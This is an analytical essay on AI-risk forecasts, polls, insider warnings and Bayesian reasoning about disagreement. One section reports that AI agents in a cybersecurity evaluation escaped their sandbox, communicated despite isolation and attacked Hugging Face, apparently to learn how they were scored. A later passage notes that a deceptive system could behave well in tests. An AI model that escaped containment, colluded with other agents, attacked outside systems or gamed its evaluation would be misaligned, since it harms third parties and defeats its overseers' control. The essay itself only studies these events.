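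Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The skeptics' general belief that the world changes slowly would therefore have helped a forecaster on many of these questions, though it would have hurt on the ones about AI.

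The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Expecting more from AI

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after 2022. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who assumed that their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have predicted progress fairly well.

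In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median guess of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

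"Almost everyone" is a little strong, though. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other tests were fairly close, and only one, for a test of hacking skills, was about 20 points too low. People seem to have forecast one year ahead reasonably well and done worse over longer periods. Todd's conclusion also suits him, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics had accused him of falling for hype. But he didn't find everything moving faster than forecast, since he and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

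The institute's LEAP panel offers the best evidence on whether people who saw all this raised their expectations, because its members answered the same question twice. In summer 2025, and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, they used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver to forecast how much AI would matter by 2040. Level 7 on the scale is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 compares with agriculture, and level 10 with the rise of humans.

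In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Four months of argument in 2022 had not comparably narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk. But about three quarters of participants in the 2026 paper ended within one level of where they had started, while 15% had gone up by more than one level and 11% had gone down by more than one.

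The institute's account of the wave gives no estimates of extinction risk, so it isn't evidence that the panel became more worried. A person could expect much faster AI progress than before and hardly change their estimate of the risk. In the following wave, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Someone who accepted those figures and moved ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise their estimate of the risk by 0.1 × (10 − 2), or 0.8 percentage points.

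Expecting AGI sooner also does not seem to make people more pessimistic. In the spring 2026 wave, the median superforecaster who assumed that AGI would come this century expected it in 2047, three years before the median expert. Yet 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

By autumn some specialists were admitting to large errors about timing. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a Defense One article from November 19, Croxton (2026) reports experts saying that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. A reporter looking for experts who have changed their minds will find some, so the article is poor evidence of how common such changes are. It also concerns when superintelligence will come rather than whether it is dangerous,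 so an accelerationist could agree with all of it and welcome the prospect.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cybersecurity skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An investigation by METR, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

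Shapiro had dismissed earlier cases of misbehavior because researchers had staged them. This time the victim was a real company. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, calls it a tangible example of AI doing something that would count as a crime if a human were involved. (People can still read the same event in opposite ways.)

A research firm called Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk at the time. It played scripts to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, they heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

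For the second round, on August 13 and 20, the firm replaced the three executives with a simple account of the break-in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a "sizable persuasive effect". It reports that what people had taken for conjecture in July had become reality in August. Many were horrified. Expert opinion had also done badly in AI Impacts' poll, so an appeal to authority may simply be a weak argument that is easy to improve on.

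The summary omits the number of participants and the sponsor. Focus groups are usually small, and the aim here was to find a message that would win support for regulation, so the firm or its client had reason to hope for a strong result. Between rounds, the firm also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledged in the script that the danger sounded like science fiction, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from Hugging Face. The firm tested an optimistic script too, which did badly, but a firm working on safety messages may not have written the best case for optimism.

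Most participants had not heard of the break-in until someone told them about it in the focus group, although people in the industry had discussed it for weeks. An argument with a real example in it persuaded them, which is different from an event changing minds by itself. This change of mind may not have mattered much for policy, either, because people in the first round had supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

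### A resignation and what followed

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". Two days later, the post had more than 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

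Coxon gave new information about what his colleagues believed, but no new evidence that AI is dangerous. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity this decade, and that executives and senior researchers who chose sensible-sounding words for the press were expressing fear in private. He told CNN that he was scared by the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, which goes back to I. J. Good, rather than by anything current models could do.

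Colleagues confirmed this almost immediately. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply to Coxon, saying Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising highly capable systems, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, as VandeHei and Allen report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings that nine people, including Coxon, had made within 72 hours, and asked why they had not spoken up sooner.

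Most of these people had changed what they were willing to say. Neither Hubinger nor Marks wrote that his estimate of the risk had gone up. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said it had been his day job to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, so he almost certainly knew about the danger already. Talking about it had been awkward for years. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which in 2023 called for reducing that risk to be a global priority, came with an explanation that such concerns "can be difficult to voice" and that the statement was meant to make this easier. Once Coxon had found an enormous audience, agreeing with him in public was presumably easier than being the first to speak.

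Paul Christiano's statement was different, because he said that recent progress had led him to see a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term". His estimate does seem to have moved, though not from zero. He had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, according to Chivers, and had more recently led safety work at the US government's center for AI standards. Because he was describing a near-term risk, the change may again have been largely about timing.

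Doubters replied just as quickly. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Forlini complained that Coxon was vague, since he named no project that should stop, showed no emails in which leaders ignored a danger, and proposed no law. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". The vagueness is a fair objection to his charge that the companies are irresponsible, which he did little to document, but a weaker objection to his claim about what their staff believe, since the staff had by then stated those beliefs themselves.

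Other critics attacked the forecasters' record. The day after Coxon's posts, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was reasonable. A day later, Bolt (2026) pointed out in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton's predictions about AI and radiology jobs had failed. This is relevant because it shows that a great researcher can overestimate how fast AI will replace people. But it is one forecast, and Todd's tally shows many recent errors in the other direction.

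Some skeptics hold views that these events could hardly have changed. On the day Coxon resigned, Karpf granted in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026) that AI is real but called the promised AI future vaporware, the industry's word for products that companies announce but never deliver. Four weeks later, spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026) argued that even the most advanced models cannot think or reason as humans do. Delivering the promised future would refute Karpf's view, but the claim that AI doesn't think as humans do is compatible with any achievement, because it is about how a machine gets its results. A solved Millennium problem or a break-in will not change the mind of someone who is skeptical for that reason.

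The most common suspicion was that the companies were advertising. VandeHei and Allen report that critics say frightening talk raises the companies' valuations and invites regulation that would protect them from competitors. This theory doesn't fit Coxon well, since he told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested and no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Drake Thomas, who still worked there, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of getting through this alive, but he had not had to make that trade.

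Losing money is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it doesn't make him right. VandeHei and Allen call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", yet think it reckless to ignore people who can see models that the public can't. How much outsiders should learn from the insiders' fear depends on what caused it. If unreleased models frightened them, outsiders can learn something new from that fear, but they can learn very little if the insiders are repeating arguments from the 2010s. Coxon's remarks to CNN sound more like the old arguments, and Christiano's mention of recent progress sounds more like new information.

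### What the polls show

Americans sounded worried after the resignation. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that September, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% saw a very small chance or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). On September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

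Polls taken before Coxon or Hugging Face already varied widely, so those numbers are weak evidence that either event changed minds. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 53% of adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that in early June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct. Fear is unlikely to have halved between the two surveys while AI kept improving. They asked different people different questions, and the September surveys asked different questions again. A person who thinks the chance is 10% could truthfully call it moderate, say they are concerned, and deny that extinction is likely.

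Polls can show a change in opinion only if they repeat a question in the same words. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% said more harm, little changed from March, although the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation had both happened in between. This suggests there was no general turn against AI, but fear of catastrophe could still have risen, since the question was only about daily life.

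Over a longer period, concern about AI jumped once. In 2022, 38% of Americans told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In 2023, as ChatGPT spread, 52% did. The figure was still 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), although AI had gone from writing passable essays to winning Olympiad gold in those three years. Perhaps people react when they first encounter a technology, and to very little after that. Or perhaps the people who were still unworried in 2023 were the hardest to worry.

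Many people also believe the warnings without trusting the companies. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were talking about existential risk as a marketing stunt, while Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. The two findings are compatible, since someone who distrusts a company has more reason to worry when it says its product is dangerous. Belief in the risk also does not reliably lead people to want AI development stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, but want its development slowed rather than stopped. Just 6% of the voters in Jain's June survey named AI among their two most important issues, far fewer than the share who expected it to end humanity.

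Fear of extinction itself has changed most clearly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The rise may be fairly recent, since a late 2024 survey of all adults with similar wording, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, found only 36% concerned.

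A comparison over three years can't separate the effect of one resignation from everything else that happened, including a change of president, and some people will have changed their political label in that time. But a 19-point rise among liberals and none among conservatives is too large a difference to attribute to a single week in September, and the split appears elsewhere. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken from September 18 to 21. Liberals and conservatives had lived through the same releases, break-ins and warnings, so the events alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried.

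## Is it reasonable to stay confident after hearing the other side?

Two careful people can start with the same credence, read the same report about AI, make no mistake in their reasoning and still end up disagreeing. So when two people's views move further apart after they hear the same news, stubbornness is sometimes the reason, but not always.

### One report, two correct answers

Bayes' rule gives the credence that a person should have in a claim after learning some evidence. If H is the claim and E is the evidence, then

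P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The top of the fraction is the probability that the claim is true and the evidence appears. The bottom is the probability that the evidence appears, whether or not the claim is true. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly.

Suppose two readers, Ines and Omar, both see a 10% chance that advanced AI will prove uncontrollable. An AI laboratory then reports a serious safety failure. Ines thinks such a report has a probability of 60% if AI is uncontrollable and 20% if it isn't. Her new credence is

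(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

Omar takes such reports as a sign that laboratories find faults and fix them, so he expects more of them in a world where people stay in control. He gives the report a probability of 20% if AI is uncontrollable and 40% if it isn't:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.38 = about 5%

Ines is now five times as worried as Omar, and both applied Bayes' rule correctly. One of them may still be badly wrong about how laboratories behave, but the rule can't show which, because it takes their probabilities as inputs.

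In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) work out when the same evidence can rationally move people's beliefs in opposite directions. People who agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis must move in the same direction, whatever credence they start with. People can move in opposite directions if they disagree about another factor that affects what the evidence means. For example, two spectators see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and the other believes Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player.

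For Ines and Omar, the further factor could be why laboratories report failures. Suppose they agree on all four of these invented probabilities:

| Why failures become public | Chance of a report if AI is uncontrollable | Chance if it is controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories find faults, fix them and publish | 15% | 42.5% |
| Laboratories can't contain or hide them | 65% | 17.5% |

Ines gives a 10% chance that the first row describes the real world, and Omar gives 90%. Neither thinks this depends on whether AI is controllable. Averaging the rows with those weights gives exactly the probabilities each of them used. If an audit settled which row was right, they would agree again, on about 4% if it was the first or 29% if it was the second. Their disagreement about AI would therefore come from a disagreement about laboratories, which is much easier to investigate.

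Disputes about other technologies can follow the same pattern. In a 1991 experiment that Jern and colleagues discuss, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that ended safely. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became surer that it wasn't. Perhaps supporters expected breakdowns and cared whether the plant could contain them, while opponents saw any breakdown as a sign of danger.

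Jern and colleagues claim only that their results can't rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the participants used it. In their simulations with random probabilities, people's beliefs moved apart in only about 5% to 12% of trials, even in setups that allowed it. Someone who claims this kind of reason for becoming more confident should therefore be able to name the further factor.

### Wanting a particular answer

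The less flattering explanation is motivated reasoning, in which a person's wish to reach a certain conclusion shapes their reasoning. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can't believe whatever they like. They need a case that seems reasonable, so they search their memories and the evidence until they can build one. Motivated reasoning is hard to spot because the resulting argument may be respectable. Bengio's admission that he looked away from the risk because he wanted to feel good about his work fits Kunda's description.

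In the classic experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, 1979) gave two invented studies to 48 Stanford students, half of them for the death penalty and half against. One study found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it did not. Both groups thought the study on their own side was better done and more convincing. After reading both, each group reported moving further towards its original view.

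Even this doesn't prove that the students were irrational. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder but thinks most experts disagree. If studies conflict mainly when the experts are wrong, two conflicting studies are evidence that the experts are wrong and the supporter is right. With Jern and colleagues' numbers, the supporter should go from 80% to about 88%, while an opponent who also feels outnumbered should go from 20% to about 12%. Something similar could happen with AI, since a skeptic can see worried safety researchers as the establishment and a concerned person can see the industry that way.

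The 1979 result has also held up less well than its fame suggests. The students estimated how far their own views had moved, and people are poor judges of that. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that mixed evidence only occasionally pushes people from a moderate position to a more extreme one. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, one of them with the death penalty materials. They got the same result when they repeated the 1979 analysis, but when they compared people they had randomly assigned to different amounts of evidence, both supporters and opponents had moved in the direction of the evidence.

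A stronger claim, known as the backfire effect, is that correcting people makes them believe a falsehood more firmly. Brendan Nyhan's work on false beliefs about Iraq's weapons helped make it famous. Five later experiments, with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, never produced it. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) writes that researchers and journalists exaggerated its importance, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

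People with extreme views respond to evidence too. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, asked 6,181 Americans to rate the accuracy of political claims, such as the claim that the economy does better under Democratic presidents. Participants then read that university research supported the claim and rated it again. Depending on the claim, 54% to 68% rated it more accurate than before, and 11% to 25% rated it less accurate. People with more extreme politics changed their ratings less, but the difference was only a point or two on a scale from −100 to 100. Participants saw very little evidence, so the study may measure trust in universities more than how people weigh a case. Still, a firm view on AI is poor evidence that someone is closed-minded in general.

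### Telling the two apart

It helps to ask people what the evidence would mean before they see it. Omar can say in advance that a report of a safety failure would lower his estimate to about 5%. But then he also has to accept what silence means. He gave the report a 38% chance of appearing, and if it doesn't appear, his estimate must rise:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.62 = about 13%

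Someone violates Bayes' rule if they find reports of AI failures reassuring because they show that testing works, and also find a lack of reports reassuring because nothing has gone wrong. So does someone who is alarmed when an AI system misbehaves and equally alarmed when it behaves well, because they assume it must be hiding something. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls that in 2018 he overheard someone concerned about AI risk say, roughly, that they would accept evidence as a reason for worry but only abstract arguments as a reason for comfort.

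Another check is to ask whether you would judge a study's method the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Shapiro fails this check, because he dismissed staged experiments in which AI systems misbehaved but trusted a chatbot's answer to a question that was at least as artificial. People concerned about AI risk can fail it too, if they believe every alarming test and explain away every reassuring one. Their skepticism is partly justified, because a deceptive system would try to behave well in tests. Good behavior is therefore weaker evidence than bad behavior, but it is still evidence.

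Neither check can show that someone's reasoning is unaffected by what they want to believe. A person can badly want a conclusion and also have a good argument for it. The checks are more useful for spotting people, including oneself, who would have reached the same conclusion whatever had happened.

### When an equal disagrees

An informed person's disagreement may itself be evidence. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when they reach different answers.

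David Christensen, who defends the conciliatory view, imagines two friends working out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and take the friend's answer about as seriously as their own. Neither can use their own calculation as a reason to favor their answer, because the disagreement has put that calculation in doubt.

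In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group ended up at roughly 20% and the skeptics at roughly 0.1%. If a concerned person and a skeptic with these estimates consider each other peers, then on the conciliatory view they should meet in the middle, but the middle can be calculated in more than one way. The ordinary average is about 10%. To reach it, the skeptic would have to treat the concerned person's opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 112, while the concerned person would need a ratio of only 2.2 in the other direction. If the two instead multiply or divide their odds by the same factor, they meet at about 1.6%, and each treats the other's opinion as evidence with a ratio of about 16.

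Giving the other side a little weight can greatly change an extreme estimate. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 20%. If the skeptic sees a 5% chance that the concerned person's number is the one to trust, the skeptic's estimate should rise to 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the original figure. If the concerned person gives the skeptic's number the same 5%, their estimate only drops from 20% to 19%. The effect applies to extreme estimates on either side. Someone who is 99.5% sure of doom, as Yudkowsky has been, and who gives the skeptic's number that 5% should raise their estimate of survival from 0.5% to about 5.5%, also an elevenfold increase.

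The skeptic can reasonably reply that if every confident prophet could move everyone's estimate this way, people would have to worry about a great many unlikely disasters. The skeptic's 0.1% may also already account for the other side's view. Someone who sees a 1 in 200 chance that 20% is right, and otherwise sees no risk, arrives at exactly 0.1%. But the skeptic would then have to explain why the chance is 1 in 200 and not 1 in 20, and "because I find their arguments weak" would beg the question, just as the diner does when he points to his own sum.

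Thomas Kelly is the best-known defender of the steadfast view. In his early version, what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports, so someone who has judged it correctly need not change their mind because a peer has misjudged it. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion carries some weight, but it must be weighed with the original evidence rather than replace it. He objects that splitting the difference makes it too easy to become reasonable. If the evidence supports 0.1% and two people misread it as 20% and 30%, averaging their estimates doesn't make 25% reasonable.

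That objection seems right, but Kelly's view gives little help to two people who each think they have read the evidence correctly, because both will conclude that they can keep their estimates. If the evidence about AI supports a 20% risk, the concerned person may keep their estimate and the skeptic should change theirs, and the reverse is true if it supports 0.1%.

Adam Elga defends a conciliatory rule that also often permits people to stay confident. Under his rule, before thinking a question through, a person should estimate how likely they are to be right if they and the other person end up disagreeing, and should keep that estimate afterwards. For the restaurant bill, the estimate would be 50%. But he also considers Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of politics and disagree about abortion. They have already argued about many related questions, such as whether people have souls,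 and Ann thinks Beth got most of them wrong. Ann therefore had no reason to think Beth was equally likely to be right about abortion, and she need not count Beth as a peer.

The dispute over AI looks a lot like Ann and Beth's. The concerned person and the skeptic also disagree about whether a very capable AI would seek power, how far to trust long chains of reasoning, and whether the slow pace of history is a good guide to the future. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of this, so both could follow Elga's rule exactly and keep their estimates of 20% and 0.1%.

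People have less reason to stay confident if the other side's answers to the related questions all come from one underlying assumption. A skeptic who thinks the world nearly always changes slowly will disagree with a concerned person on a dozen questions, but that is closer to one disagreement than to twelve, so it is weak evidence that the skeptic is a bad judge.

Experts and superforecasters have so far been about equally accurate on the 2022 tournament's questions. This evidence doesn't depend on their dispute over AI risk, and it means neither group can easily dismiss the other as poor forecasters in general. But nobody has a record of predicting what happens after people build a superintelligence, so the results can't show that the two groups are equally reliable on the question that divides them most.

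### Ignoring an argument without refuting it

People sometimes admit they can't find the flaw in an argument but still refuse to believe its conclusion. Scott Alexander defends this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay he reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2019.

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had been taken in. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this continued for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe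 the professors.

He gives a Bayesian reason for this. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then hearing a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his mind. The ratio depends on the listener. For someone who finds 90% of true arguments and 60% of false ones convincing, it is 1.5, so a convincing argument should raise a credence of 10% to about 14%.

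A law student who commented on the essay gave an example of refusing to be persuaded that worked out well. The student found the legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization in early twentieth-century America very convincing. When the Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons.

However, Alexander's policy does not determine which view of AI to keep. He could fall back on a consensus of archaeologists, but Hinton, Bengio and LeCun do not agree about AI. Someone who ignores the arguments and adopts the median answer from the 2023 survey of AI researchers will settle at 5%. Someone who falls back on the fact that humanity has survived everything so far may settle well below 1%. The policy makes people firmer in whatever view they already hold, so a concerned person can also use it to ignore clever reassurances.

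It also suits some people better than others. Alexander applies it mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning. A newcomer to AI who hears two fluent speakers has a good excuse for not choosing between them, but an AI researcher ought to be able to say which step of the argument is wrong.

Alexander admits that the policy has a drawback. He thinks people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that something everybody believes is false. If everyone ignored arguments about AI, they could learn about the danger only from events. That works well for most technologies, because people can learn from the first accident. It would fail if the first serious loss of control were permanent, as many concerned people expect. If the skeptics are right, though,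 a society that acts on every frightening argument it can't refute will give up useful technology needlessly.

### Changes of mind that people can see coming

Carlsmith thinks it is usually a mistake for people who distrust arguments to wait until AI becomes impressive before they start worrying. If they can already tell that seeing much better AI would make them more worried, and they trust that reaction, they should be more worried now.

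He gives the example of someone who, in 2023, thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Today's estimate should then be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

GPT-6 feels remote, so the person answers from intuition and says 10%. They expect the model to arrive, but they will still be surprised by their alarm when it does.

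Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures imply a risk of 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%, if such AI arrives. When he imagined facing a machine that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards.

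The same check applies to the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, and ended with a 0.12% risk of catastrophe. Someone who holds both views must expect that, if such AI arrived, they would on average still put the risk at no more than about 0.13%. Some of the skeptics could probably accept this, because they thought any serious danger would come centuries later.

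Some predictable changes in belief are reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers. A passenger on a riverboat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the passenger will pass an all-clear sign after one mile. The passenger is therefore 80% confident of seeing no sign and raising the estimated risk of death to 10%. In the same way, a person who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to be dangerous can expect to become slightly more worried, though not to jump to 50%.

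Concerned people can predictably shift in the opposite direction. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that anyone who thinks doom will come by 2050 or not at all, with a constant chance each year, should become a little less worried every year that it doesn't come. Carlsmith's limits also apply to concerned people. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is less than a 1% chance that their confidence will ever drop to 99%.

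The argument's weak point is that people must trust their future selves. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying, who knows they will overestimate the danger once on the plane and shouldn't raise their estimate at home to match. He trusts his future self more about AI, because his future self will know more. A skeptic may reply that a charming or menacing machine could frighten people without being evidence of an approaching catastrophe. The argument shows that what people think now conflicts with what they expect to think later. They can resolve the conflict by worrying now or by deciding not to trust the later fear.

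The argument also doesn't show that everyone who has grown more worried since 2023 was unreasonable. Carlsmith says that a rise in worry makes sense for someone who expected AI to improve more slowly, as most forecasters did. Only people who saw the progress coming and were still alarmed by it need to explain why their worry grew.

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, raises a deeper challenge in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. He describes Nathan, who has no political opinions but is about to form some. Nathan is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety. He treats the two questions as independent, so he is also 50% confident that the claims are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people end up as Republicans who accept both claims or Democrats who reject both. Suppose he thinks he has at least a 40% chance of joining each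 party, and that whichever he joins, he will be at least 70% confident in its position on the pair. Then he must expect his confidence that the claims are both true or both false to rise, on average, to at least 0.8 × 70%, or 56%. Standard Bayesian updating rules this out, because the confidence he expects to have later must, on average, equal the 50% he has now.

Nathan may simply be about to absorb his friends' opinions. But in *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable changes of opinion can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that even a careful person can't be sure what it supports. People don't have time to examine every argument equally closely, so a concerned person may look for flaws in the skeptics' arguments and find real ones, while a skeptic does the same to the arguments for concern. As Dorst told MIT News, they look for flaws "in different places". Each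 learns something true, and their views move apart in a way that both could have predicted.

Evidence about the long-term behavior of machines that don't exist yet is surely ambiguous, so Carlsmith's rule may be too strict for the subject he applies it to. Dorst's argument also makes one-sided scrutiny a less reliable sign of motivated reasoning. But it doesn't justify every predictable change. Someone who expects to become more concerned because their new colleagues are concerned can't use the argument to defend that change unless the colleagues will also help them learn something about AI.

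Many people's estimates of AI risk swing back and forth. Carlsmith writes that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the case for doom sounds oddly specific. One of his readers calculated that a consistent person's estimate should have less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are thinking about. If so, their current estimate is a poor guide to what they would believe after considering everything they know.

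Carlsmith warns against using his argument as a reason not to change one's mind. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. If someone with that estimate later came to think that 20% was right, the old figure would imply that the change had less than a one in a million chance. Carlsmith thinks it is more likely that the old estimate was far too low, and that the person should just say "oops" and change their mind rather than distrust the new estimate.

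## How much of a person's view comes from the people around them?

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants in their adversarial collaboration how they would react if certain other people changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. Among the questions that would resolve by then, the most informative for the median skeptic was whether superforecasters would change their minds, while for the median concerned participant it was whether highly respected alignment researchers would. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

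| Who might change their minds | Skeptics, if they do | Skeptics, if they don't | Concerned, if they do | Concerned, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |
| Alignment researchers | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 32% |

The median skeptic would put the risk fifty times as high if superforecasters changed their minds as if they didn't. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, so this was largely a question about their own colleagues. Concerned participants would respond to a change of mind among either superforecasters or alignment researchers. The skeptics' indifference to alignment researchers may reflect where those researchers started rather than disdain. The researchers were already worried, so a change of mind would presumably make them less so, and that may tell little to someone who already puts the risk at 0.1%.

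The questions about peers ranked first, but they weren't decisive. For the median skeptic, finding out about the superforecasters would be worth about 1% as much as finding out whether the catastrophe would happen. For the median concerned participant, finding out about the alignment researchers would be worth about 2%. The other questions were worth even less.

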